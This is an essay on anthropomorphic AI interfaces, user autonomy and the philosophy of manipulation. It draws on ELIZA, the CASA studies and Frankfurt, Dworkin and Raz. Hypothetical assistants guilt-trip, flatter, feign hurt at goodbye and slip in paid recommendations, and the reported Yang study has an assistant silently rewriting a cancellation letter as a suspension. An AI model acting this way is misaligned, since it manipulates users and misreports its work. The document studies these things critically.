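# User Autonomy and Psychological Manipulation in Human-Like AI Interfaces

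## What makes an AI system human-like and how people respond

Conversational AI systems answer people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help with work, study and everyday questions. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a continuing emotional relationship. Although the two kinds are marketed differently, people turn to both for company and emotional support, according to *Tool or Companion?* (2026).

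Human-like AI systems talk much as people do, can recall earlier conversations and seem warm, and users tend to respond in kind. This gives the systems, and the companies that run them, considerable influence. Some of that influence plainly respects users' autonomy, their capacity to form, examine and act on their own reasons and values, but some may be manipulation, which bypasses or degrades a person's reasoning. The two are hard to tell apart even when one person influences another.

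ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026. CTV News later reported OpenAI's announcement that it had passed 1 billion active users, less than four years after launch. If a habit of speech swayed 1% of those users, it would affect about 10 million people.

### The cues and where they come from

A human-like cue is a feature of an AI system that can lead people to treat it as a person. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) lists nineteen of them, drawing on earlier research into social robots and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Thirteen are things a system can say, and the other six concern its name, voice, face, movement and general appearance. The table below regroups the list and adds timing and humour.

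| Kind of cue | Examples | Usual origin |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and movement | An avatar with a human face; a robot's fluid gestures | Interface or hardware design |
| Name and voice | "Alexa"; realistic speech | Interface design |
| Timing and typing style | A "typing" icon, emojis, a pause before the reply | Interface design, or instructions to the model |
| First-person speech | "I'm available to help you anytime" | Human text in the training data |
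| Claims of feeling, taste, personal history or bodily life | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well"; "I really don't like pop music" | Human text in the training data |
| Talk of a relationship | "You're my best friend" | Training data; in companion apps, often design |
| Memory | "I remember you telling me you were a fan of this band" | A product feature that stores past talks |
| Humour | Jokes, playful replies | Designers' scripts in older voice assistants; training data in language models |

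The company behind a system chooses interface cues such as its name, its voice, and the three dots that pulse while a reply loads, but verbal cues arise partly from training. A language model imitates its training text, which comes mostly from people, who write about their childhoods and feelings. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis which found that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used training sources contain remarks that would count as human-like coming from a machine, such as a claim to have cried at a film. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. If raters prefer the warmer of two replies, warm replies become more frequent, whether or not anyone intended this.

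Developers can also deliberately design how a system talks, and some researchers train models to sound human. *HAL* (2026) starts from 557 games in which a judge held one conversation with a person and one with an AI system and had to pick out the person. The judges were right 54.58% of the time, slightly better than chance. The researchers then had language models judge the same games and condensed the models' reasons into 32 traits of human-sounding conversation, which can serve as a target for training. An operator can also change a model's manner without retraining it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, made one chatbot empathetic and chatty for some participants and dry and factual for others by changing only its written instructions. A chatbot's warmth may therefore be an accident of the data,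 a by-product of the ratings or a deliberate choice, and users can't tell which from the conversation alone.

Human-like cues remain even when a system denies being human. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) coded 2,000 ChatGPT replies from a public collection of real chats, along with answers to 100 prompts of their own, and identified 17 human-like behaviours. The coding was generous (an apology for a confusion counts), and a stricter reader would want a shorter list. Direct questions about inner life often drew a disclaimer, but the disclaimers still used the human-like first person, along the lines of "As an AI language model, I can understand that".

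### From ELIZA to the social-actor experiments

People were responding to such cues long before language models existed. In the mid-1960s, MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program called ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly repeats a patient's words back as questions. Weizenbaum's paper *ELIZA* (1966) explains how the program works. It scans the typed sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence with a template and inserts the pieces into a stock reply. For the input "It seems that you hate me", a template picks out the text between "you" and "me", and a matching rule produces "What makes you think I hate you". The program does not use the meaning of "hate" to produce this reply. If it finds no keyword, it prints an empty remark or reuses something the user typed earlier.

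Much of the sense of being understood came from the program's role as a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum observed that the speaker attributes knowledge and insight to the partner, and so keeps up the sense of being understood.

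In a well-known story, Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with such a program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's output is now called the ELIZA effect. The story is weak evidence, however. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) shows that later writers often confuse the secretary with the "young lady" of the published transcript, and that this transcript exists in several versions, some edited by hand. "Delusional" also seems too strong for what the secretary did, since someone typing private things may want to be alone whatever they believe about the machine.

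In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran controlled experiments under the slogan "computers are social actors". Nass (1992) reported in a talk abstract, *Computers Are Social Actors*, that experienced computer users judged computers by social rules, such as that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. The best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested politeness. Students read 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer, took a twelve-question test and then read the computer's marking, in which the program also praised its own teaching. The program had no voice or face and called itself "this computer", never "I". Some students then rated the tutor on the same computer, others on an identical one in another room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, a large difference that would not be expected if people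 treated computers as mere equipment. The students were kinder to the computer that was asking, much as people speak more kindly of a teacher who asks them directly.

The 1994 study had only ten students in each condition, and its result has not lasted. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. If so, chatbots should also lose their effect within a generation. But Heyselaar concedes that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume that computers share data. The scores fit that explanation rather well, since both are close to the polite score from 1994 and well above the frank one, though a comparison across thirty years and two universities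 is weak evidence.

Other work, which Akbulut and colleagues summarise, suggests that how socially people behave towards a technology depends on the cues it gives. On that view, people today may have no social response to a bare desktop computer but a strong one to an assistant with a name, a voice and a memory.

### Why people respond this way

Akbulut and colleagues adopt an explanation from the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. People know far more about human beings than about anything else, so when something unfamiliar behaves a little like a person, they first draw on what they know about people. Two motives strengthen this habit. One is the wish to explain and predict what is happening, and "it misunderstood me" is a much easier explanation than one about the statistics of word sequences. The other is the wish for company. In one experiment, people whom researchers had made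 more aware of their own loneliness saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human.

Nass and Byron Reeves offered a different account, described by Heyselaar. They argued that for nearly all of human evolution, anything that talked or gave praise was a person, so the brain reacts to it as one before reflection starts. On this account, people can respond socially to a machine without believing it is human. This matters for remedies, because information can correct a false belief but may not stop a reflex.

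People's social responses to an AI system can be hard to separate from their beliefs about whether it is conscious. *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* (Gleick, 2026), a hostile essay, recounts how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours with Claude, renamed it Claudia and wrote of such systems, "I totally forget that they are machines." Dawkins came to think that Claude may be conscious. He also had doubts, but reported keeping them from Claudia for fear of hurting her feelings.

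### Cues over a whole conversation

Single replies are a poor basis for studying human-like behaviour in AI systems, because cues may take a while to appear. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had a language model play the user in 960 conversations with each of four systems. Each conversation had five user messages and five replies. Three other models checked every reply for fourteen human-like behaviours. The four systems showed similar patterns of these behaviours. Saying "I" and validating the user's feelings each appeared in more than half of all replies, and the cues were most frequent when the simulated user wanted friendship or life coaching.

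For nine of the fourteen behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn. This is a good reason to test systems over several turns, but it doesn't show that they become more human-like as a conversation goes on. Even if a cue had a constant one-in-ten chance of appearing in each turn, it would first appear after the opening turn in about three-quarters of the conversations that contained it. Stronger evidence of build-up is that human-like cues were more likely in a reply when the previous reply had contained one, most clearly for rarer cues such as claims of feeling or of having a body. Even this could partly reflect the topic, since some conversations invite such talk throughout. The systems date from 2024, and the researchers wrote the opening messages to draw the behaviours out, so the frequencies don't show how often present models behave this way in ordinary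 use.

In the same study, participants rated a model as more human-like when it used more of these cues. The 1,101 participants each talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of the model. They rated the version with many cues 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the version with few cues 3.25.

When people explain why a chatbot does or doesn't seem human, they mention how it converses far more often than whether it is conscious. In the first of their two experiments, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with a system that all of them knew was a chatbot. Afterward, 68% called it human-like, and 75% called it conscious on a rating scale. But when an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 22.5% the speed of its replies. Fewer than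 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The 75% figure probably reflects people's willingness to choose that answer when it was offered more than a considered view about machine minds.

Their second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, varied the cues. The human-like version had a name, a human emoji, uneven reply times, informal language and a warm manner. It raised ratings of human-likeness by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but a design that increased trust or engagement in one country could reduce it in another. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' social responses, with much variation between settings. Some people dislike the cues. The older adults and caregivers in *Voice Assistants for Mental Health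 Services* (2024) found emotional expressions unnatural from what they regarded as an object. A human-like manner therefore has a small effect on average, but it may have a larger effect on people who are lonely or distressed.

### Why designers want it

There are good reasons to build human-like AI systems. Speech and ordinary conversation are easier to use than menus, especially for children, older people and people with disabilities, and Karami and colleagues add comfort and motivation to these benefits. *Factors Influencing the Acceptability, Acceptance, and Adoption of Conversational Agents* (2023), a review of health chatbots, found that human-likeness had a critical influence on acceptance in 49 of 73 studies of patients. Patients wanted the systems to be warm, funny and caring, and liked that they were always available.

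The other reason is commercial. People return to a product they enjoy talking to, and Ferrario and colleagues point out that the company gains from the extra engagement while users and institutions may bear the harm. Companion apps advertise this appeal openly, as in the Character.AI slogan quoted by Gleick, "Meet AIs that feel alive." General assistants have moved in the same direction. Researchers writing for the University of Sydney point to ChatGPT's selectable personalities, its voice mode and its follow-up questions, which keep a conversation going. A follow-up question can both help a user think and lengthen the session, so it is hard to infer a company's motives from its design.

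### A sleepless user

In a hypothetical case, a person who has slept badly for weeks asks a voice assistant for help at two in the morning. The assistant has a name and a low, unhurried voice, and it recalls that the user started a new job in the spring. It says, "I'm sorry, that sounds exhausting," before giving advice.

The assistant might next explain why getting up at a fixed time could help and how certain that is. It might list that remedy first and three others after it, because most tired people choose the first. It might tell the user they are handling things wisely, sound hurt when they try to end the conversation, or recommend a pillow whose maker paid for the mention. The assistant sounds equally kind in every case, and the user may end up doing something sensible about their sleep. Which of these ways of influencing the user leave the choice to them?

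## Autonomy: what makes a choice the user's own

Whether the sleepless user's choice is still theirs depends on what makes any choice a person's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an autonomous person's reasons and motives must be ones they take as their own and "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". Accounts of autonomy often include two kinds of condition, competence and authenticity. Competence covers rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity concerns whether a person's motives are their own, since someone can get what they want while the want feels foreign to them.

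Autonomy can vary from one part of life to another. An addicted smoker may run the rest of their life well but be unable to control their smoking. Similarly, an assistant could weaken a user's judgement about sleep without affecting their judgement about money. Philosophers also distinguish a basic level of autonomy, which most adults reach, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Only the basic level is useful for judging an AI system, because every user falls short of the ideal regardless of what the system does.

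The rival theories come apart over four versions of the sleepless user:

- One user knowingly hands the decision over. They ask the assistant to set their bedtime and alarm for a month, knowing that it makes mistakes and that they can cancel whenever they like.
- Another accepts advice without thinking. The assistant recommends getting up at six every day, and the user, half asleep, sets the alarm.
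- Another endorses a preference that the assistant instilled. For months it has praised them whenever they stayed to talk after midnight and turned cool when they left. They now prefer these talks to sleeping or phoning a sister, and they are glad to be that way.
- Another has real options but hears of only one. A nearby clinic has free appointments and a good course of therapy is available online, but the assistant mentions only the six o'clock alarm.

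### Endorsing one's own desires

The most influential account starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), a paper about free will that later philosophers used to build theories of autonomy. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act. People also have desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand the patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a person's desire that a particular desire be the one that moves them to act.

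Frankfurt illustrates the idea with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, so the desire he acts on is in one sense not his own. The wanton addict has no preference about which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with the addiction and would renew it if it faded. He could not have stopped, so his will is not free, but Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug "freely and of his own free will" because he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

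In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson objects that second-order desires are only more desires. Someone can be as indifferent to which of them wins as the wanton addict is to which craving wins, so a higher level only adds more competing desires. Frankfurt had already replied that a decisive commitment settles the matter for every higher level at once. Watson rightly finds this arbitrary, since it stops the regress without explaining why that commitment counts as the person's own. He appeals instead to a person's values, the ends and principles they would defend in a "cool and non-self-deceptive moment". The difference matters in practice because what someone wants to want at two in the morning may not be what they would defend at noon.

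Gerald Dworkin's version addresses another weakness, that someone else may have produced the endorsement. According to *Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), Dworkin requires that the person identify with their desires and values after critical reflection, and that no influence has made that process "in some way alien to the individual". He calls the second condition procedural independence. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* lists manipulation, coercion and psychological disturbance among the things that defeat it, and adds that the theory still has to specify such conditions.

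It would be circular to define manipulation as whatever spoils autonomy and autonomy as endorsement free of manipulation. Defining manipulation separately, by its effect on a person's reasoning, avoids this problem. Vice argues that even Dworkin's two conditions together are too weak, because some people meet both and clearly lack autonomy. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, instead considers how a person came to hold a value, and counts it as authentic only if coercion and manipulation played no part.

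### Options, independence and other people

In Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), autonomy depends on a person's circumstances as well as their mind. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists Raz's three conditions: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which means that no one else imposes their will on the person by coercion or manipulation. Raz imagines a man trapped for life at the bottom of a pit, with enough food to survive, who can decide little more than when to eat and whether to scratch an ear. His life is not autonomous, even if he wholeheartedly endorses those decisions.

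Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, explains that for Raz these conditions make up the capacity for autonomy, while using it with some success is a further achievement. Raz also holds that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of good things, so a person loses nothing of value when a bad option disappears. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* judges this too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of options. The dispute matters for an assistant that leaves out whatever its developer thinks is bad for the user. On Raz's view, the omission may do no harm to the user's autonomy, provided that the developer is right.

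Relational theories grew out of feminist criticism of the ideal of the self-made man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* reports that these critics doubt self-sufficiency is worth promoting. People learn to judge for themselves partly because others take their judgement seriously, and some relational philosophers hold that such recognition is part of what autonomy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two difficult cases for this claim. Runaway slaves pursued freedom even though everyone around them denied their standing, and a brash teenager can have plenty of self-trust but poor judgement. These cases suggest that support from others usually helps people become autonomous but is not part of what autonomy is.

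On this view, relying on a warm assistant can help or harm users' autonomy, depending on whether it makes them better or worse at judging things for themselves. The example of the teenager illustrates the risk of an assistant that keeps telling users how wisely they are handling things, since their confidence can grow while their judgement does not improve.

### Two dimensions and a questionnaire

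The philosopher Carina Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own, and agency means that the person can act on them and has meaningful options. The distinction is useful because improving one may do nothing for the other. A longer list of sleep remedies would help the user who heard of only one, but it would do little to change a preference that the assistant had instilled over months.

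*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) summarises self-determination theory, a psychological account that treats autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness. People have autonomous motivation when they endorse what they do as a genuine expression of themselves. Researchers usually measure this by asking people how willingly they act and how pressured they feel. Unlike philosophical theories, these questionnaires can compare thousands of users, but they record only how a choice feels to the person making it. A user's score therefore stays high even if an assistant has produced the feeling of endorsement.

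### Where the verdicts differ

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Raz were not writing about chatbots, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from their theories.

| View | Hands the decision over knowingly | Accepts advice without thinking | Endorses an instilled preference | Hears of only one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: endorsement | Own choice | Own choice, if they want such advice to move them | Own choice | Own choice |
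| Dworkin: endorsement with procedural independence | Own choice | Own choice, if their trust in the assistant has stood up to reflection | Not their own | Unclear |
| Raz: abilities, options, independence | Own choice, while alternatives stay open | Own choice, if they could have judged the advice | Not their own, if manipulation produced it | Falls short if the options they know of are too few |
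| Relational views | Own choice, if the reliance supports their judgement | Depends on whether they feel able to question the assistant | Usually not their own | Depends on whether they have others to ask |
| Self-determination questionnaires | High score | Probably a high score | High score | High score |

Delegation that a user knowingly chooses raises the fewest problems for autonomy. Dworkin accepts that a person can autonomously choose to live at someone else's command, so letting an AI set one's bedtime is no difficulty. Some relational philosophers deny that anyone who lives under another's authority is autonomous, however freely they entered the arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a drawback of that position, which is that "autonomous" then describes only the lives a theorist approves of. A user who can cancel at any time is far from living under another's authority.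 But if a year of delegation left them unable to plan a night's sleep, that would be a loss under every philosophical view in the table.

Theories that require critical reflection for autonomy have trouble with unthinking acceptance, because most everyday choices would fail the requirement. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that people are autonomous when their actions flow from their commitments, and that no procedure of reflection makes them so. Frankfurt also allows that a person's will may match their higher-order volitions in a "thoughtless and spontaneous" way, as when someone who wants to be kind simply is kind. So a half-asleep user who cares about sleeping well, and has good grounds to trust the assistant, can set the alarm autonomously without weighing anything. Trust is the weakest part of this case. If the assistant's past advice worked, the user has a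 reason for relying on it that they could defend the next day, but a user who relies on it because its voice is low and unhurried may have no such reason.

The theories disagree most sharply about instilled preferences. In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and concludes that both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. He may well be right about responsibility, but endorsement alone is a poor test for a product, because a company could pass it by getting users to like what the product has done to them. Dworkin, Hyun and Raz can all fault the company because they consider where the endorsement came from.

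Endorsement theories focus on the desire a person acts on and mostly leave out the alternatives they never considered, so they don't adequately cover the user who hears of only one option. Raz's theory is more useful here, although it leaves open whether an option counts when the person has never heard of it. In practice, such an option can't count for much, since nobody can choose a clinic they don't know exists.

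Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment suggests that what an AI system mentions can affect large decisions. They asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a real decision they were unsure about, such as whether to go to law school or medical school. Some participants then talked to an AI avatar of themselves thirty years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice. The avatar spoke as if it had lived with one of the two choices. Compared with people who only imagined their future, those who met a single avatar moved towards the option it represented. Participants who met an avatar for each option moved in both directions. Some also met an avatar for a third path that the system devised from their stated goals, and more of them took up a new alternative than in the comparison group.

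The researchers recorded only what people said they would choose straight after the conversation, not what they went on to do. A change of mind is not a sign of lost autonomy, since participants who began with a stronger sense of agency were more likely to revise their choice. The one-sided shift is the worrying result, because a participant who heard only one avatar describe its life could not tell from that account how attractive the other life could sound.

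### If every preference comes from other people

A sceptic can reply that this account depends on a distinction nobody can draw, between preferences that are a person's own and preferences that come from outside. Parents, friends, advertisers and a native language shaped every preference the sleepless user has, including the standards they use when they reflect. If outside influence stops a preference from being someone's own, nobody has any preferences of their own, and an assistant that instils one more has done nothing unusual.

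*Exotic Journeys* summarises Dworkin as accepting that people do not choose their first desires and convictions, which come from biology and surroundings. But people can reflect on these desires and form an attitude towards them. In Dworkin's example, someone wants to learn to ski and believes that the thrill is the whole reason, then discovers that the wish comes from envy of a brother who has always been good at sport. They may now wish that envy didn't move them, or they may keep the desire knowing where it came from, in which case it is their own.

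This gives half of the usual reply to the sceptic, which is that a preference is a person's own if they keep it after learning how they got it. The other half concerns how the preference was shaped. A friend who argues for early nights gives the user reasons they can check and reject. An assistant that is warm after midnight and cool at goodbye keeps the user talking whether or not they have any reason to stay. A fair requirement is that the shaping leaves people able to later examine what they have acquired and drop it. Requiring reasons at every step would be too strict, because parents instil habits in children long before the children can reason about them.

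Neither half of the test is enough alone. A user thoroughly shaped by an assistant might learn how it was done and not object, since the influence could have reached the judgement they use to assess it. It is also unclear whose reflection counts. If the actual user's reflection counts, a tired or bad judgement can pass the test. If an ideally reasonable user's reflection counts, the actual user is no longer the one governing, a problem the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises for theories that appeal to hypothetical reflection. The Routledge Encyclopedia's answer seems good enough for ordinary cases. People never escape influence altogether, but they can get enough distance from their values to criticise them, and accepting a value is not arbitrary when they judge that further reflection would confirm it.

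The sceptic's argument is also weaker when applied to AI products than to upbringing. Nobody can trace all the causes of an adult's taste for company. But when a user develops a taste for talking to a chatbot after midnight, the developer may have the written instructions, training targets and conversation logs that helped produce it, and could show the user at least some of them.

### Welfare, freedom, settings and the final click

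Autonomy differs from welfare. Tricking a user into going to bed by eleven might do them good, but it bypasses their judgement. A user who stays up reading a novel, knowing they will sleep too little, makes an autonomous choice that is bad for their welfare. John Stuart Mill, though, counted autonomy among the elements of well-being, and on that view even a helpful trick does the user some harm.

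Freedom of choice concerns what a person is able to do, whereas autonomy, in most accounts, concerns the desires that move them to do it. Frankfurt observes that someone who has lost their freedom of action without noticing may form their will as freely as before. Conversely, a person can have every option open and choose the one that somebody trained them to want. Raz distinguishes the two less sharply because he counts adequate options as part of autonomy.

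Control over settings gives users less autonomy than it may seem to. A menu for switching off memory or choosing a plainer voice helps users who understand how those features affect them. But a warm voice may itself make a user want to keep it. A user may also be fully autonomous without ever opening the menu.

The word "autonomy" can also refer to a right. *Constructing the Inner Citadel* distinguishes the psychological condition of governing oneself from the right to do so without interference, and holds that someone can violate this right without impairing the person's capacity to evaluate their choices. If a company designs an assistant to make users feel guilty about leaving, a user who sees through it and leaves has made their own choice, but the company may still have wronged them.

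A click shows which option a user took, but not what they understood, what other options they had heard of or where their preference came from. This matters when developers point out that an assistant only suggests and that the user makes the last click. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) gives experimental evidence that the gap between what users click and what they understand or prefer can be wide. The 360 participants managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a start-up and worked on a letter supporting it with an assistant whose replies Yang had scripted. After the lead investor pulled out, every participant chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without marking the change. They could read the full letter before sending it, asking for changes or holding it back.

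Of the 60 participants whose assistant changed their cancellation letter to a suspension letter, 45 sent the suspension and only seven sent a letter that cancelled. In a comparison group whose assistant obeyed, 53 of 60 sent the cancellation they had asked for. Participants who got the altered letter rated the assistant's attempts to change their mind at 2.37 out of 7, about the same as the comparison group's 2.57. A questionnaire about felt pressure would probably not have detected the substitution either.

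Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 afterwards said that they wanted suspension. The letter may have changed some minds, but it can't explain all 34, because 26 of the 60 people with the obedient assistant also went back to suspension. The other eleven still said that they wanted to cancel. Yang asked only after the letters had been sent, so some of the eleven may have noticed the wording and let it pass, especially since the scenario was made up and the letter had no real consequences. Any who missed the wording would pass Frankfurt's test, because they wanted to cancel and could fully endorse that desire. But they would have lacked agency in Prunkl's sense, because the action they approved did not carry out their decision.

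Other participants used an assistant that openly questioned the withdrawal before writing anything. Fewer of them sent a letter, between 47% and 60% depending on how the assistant objected, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

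## Manipulation: how it differs from persuasion, nudging and coercion

Yang's participants could weigh an assistant's objections when it openly questioned their decision, but not a change of wording they had not noticed. Most people would call the altered letter manipulative and the open objections fair. Explaining the difference in general is harder, and the leading accounts of manipulation disagree about ordinary cases.

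Persuasion, coercion and nudging are easier to define than manipulation. Rational persuasion offers true facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the person examines them. Coercion removes options or attaches threats to them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that coercion leaves the victim's judgement intact. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint has reasoned well about a bad set of options. A nudge keeps every option available but changes how they are presented so that people choose one of them more often. Deception, which causes a false belief, is one way to manipulate people, but true statements can also manipulate them. For example, someone could keep a friend off a plane by mentioning several real, recent crashes.

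One conversation can mix these forms of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who gives a client good evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. The labels can also be hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine may exert coercive power if it hides results from someone who relies on it. This seems closer to manipulation than to coercion. The sleepless user who hears only about the six o'clock alarm can still book the clinic, but the assistant has given them a misleading picture of their options.

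### Five accounts

- Bypassing reason: the legal scholar Cass Sunstein holds that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The philosopher Allen Wood similarly describes manipulation as getting round or subverting rational choice.
- Hidden influence: for Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, online manipulation uses information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide.
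- Faulty mental states: for the philosopher Robert Noggle, a manipulator gets someone to hold a false belief, to want something they have no good reason to want, or to feel an emotion that does not fit the situation.
- Pressure: a manipulator makes refusal unpleasant or costly, but still leaves the person an acceptable alternative.
- Careless influence: for Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, people act manipulatively when they try to get someone to do, think or feel something and do not care whether their method reveals any reasons that person has for it.

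Sunstein's definition depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". How much one person should encourage another to reflect is a moral question, so the definition already assumes a view about proper influence. Klenk avoids this by treating manipulation as morally neutral. Parents often use whatever method gets a small child to put on a coat, and on Klenk's account this is manipulation, though it is usually not wrong.

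### The accounts applied to a sleepless user

Five variants of the sleepless user's conversation bring out the differences:

- Plain evidence: the assistant explains why getting up at a fixed time helps and how certain that is.
- Default: the assistant's sleep plan arrives with the alarm already set for six, and the user leaves it there.
- Open guilt trip: the assistant says it will worry all night if the user ignores the plan, and the user sees exactly what the remark is for.
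- Timed remark: at two in the morning the assistant truthfully mentions that tired drivers have more accidents, then offers a paid sleep course. The company chose that hour because people buy more when they are exhausted.
- Tuned system: a developer trains the assistant to lengthen conversations. It learns to end its replies with a small worry that brings the user back. Nobody planned this or has noticed it.

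Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions.

| Account | Plain evidence | Default | Open guilt trip | Timed remark | Tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No | Often | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | Only if its purpose is hidden | No | Yes | No, without intent |
| Faulty mental state | No | No, unless it misleads | Yes, if the guilt is unwarranted | Unclear | Yes in effect, if the worry is unwarranted |
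| Pressure | No | No | Yes | No | Only if it makes leaving unpleasant |
| Careless influence | No, if chosen to inform | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Yes | Yes for a careless developer |

Klenk's definition can count even the presentation of plain evidence as manipulative. Suppose a company explains the research only because tests showed that explanations keep subscribers, and would have used flattery if that had worked better. The company is then manipulative by Klenk's definition, although the user gets the same sound argument as before. Klenk accepts that a great many sales would count, and replies that not everything manipulative is wrong. The reply is consistent, but it makes the term less useful to someone who wants to know whether to trust a particular piece of advice. The definition still identifies a real danger, because such a company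 will drop the evidence as soon as something else works better.

Defaults are a problem for Sunstein's view that most nudges are not manipulative, because they can work with little deliberation. When a country registers people as organ donors unless they opt out, registrations rise greatly, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to inertia and the effort of changing a setting. A better test is whether people would be mistaken about the default's purpose. Suppose an app has a default time of six in the morning. The default bypasses users' judgement if the developer chose it to bring them back to the app before breakfast, while they assume it suits their sleep. It does not if six is a sensible starting point and users can see how to change it.

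The standard objection to the hidden-influence account is that guilt trips can be open. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a holiday in New York and her father Mike, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She feels very guilty and cancels. Mike need not hide anything to achieve this. A defender of the account can answer that Mike persuaded Janice with a bad reason if she was able to resist, and coerced her if she was not. Neither description fits well. Mike leaves her an acceptable alternative to cancelling, but he also does more than offer a reason for her to assess, because he repeats it until she feels guilty enough to cancel.

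Another of Klenk's examples is closer to AI. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, is nearly thirty and has no plans to have children when she starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore the advertisements, but she still begins to doubt her decision. If cases like hers are common, telling users how a system influences them will not always protect them.

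Klenk has another argument, which does not depend on intuitions about examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a car buyer who sees through the seller's appeal to their pride has not been manipulated, so whether manipulation occurs depends on how alert the victim is. Governments might then prefer to educate the public rather than restrain sellers. This objection loses some force if we separate attempted manipulation from successful manipulation. A lie is still a lie when nobody believes it, and a scheme to influence people secretly can be manipulative even when it fails. But the distinction doesn't help with Janice's case, because Mike never tried to hide anything.

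Mike's case is also a problem for Noggle's original account, in which a manipulator moves someone away from what the manipulator regards as the right belief, desire or emotion. Mike sincerely thinks Janice ought to feel guilty, so on this account he isn't manipulating her. The original account is nearly unusable for chatbots because an AI system may have no sincere view about how guilty anyone should feel. It works better if the test is whether the guilt is actually out of proportion.

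The timed remark is harder for Noggle's account to explain, because the belief is true and some worry about driving is reasonable. One could say that the user gives the fact too much weight at two in the morning, but then giving a fact too much weight has to count as a faulty state. The hidden-influence account explains this case best, because the user hears the remark but does not know why it came at that hour.

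No account handles all five cases easily. For AI systems, the most useful definition is probably the one from El-Sayed and colleagues. They call outputs manipulative if they are likely to change what people believe, prefer or do, by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade their decision-making. This requires neither secrecy nor intent, so it can cover the guilt trip, the timed remark and the tuned system. El-Sayed and colleagues also borrow a distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it. The first kind works outside a person's awareness. The second, which includes Mike's guilt trip on Janice, stirs up an emotion that the person notices but that overrides their considered judgement.

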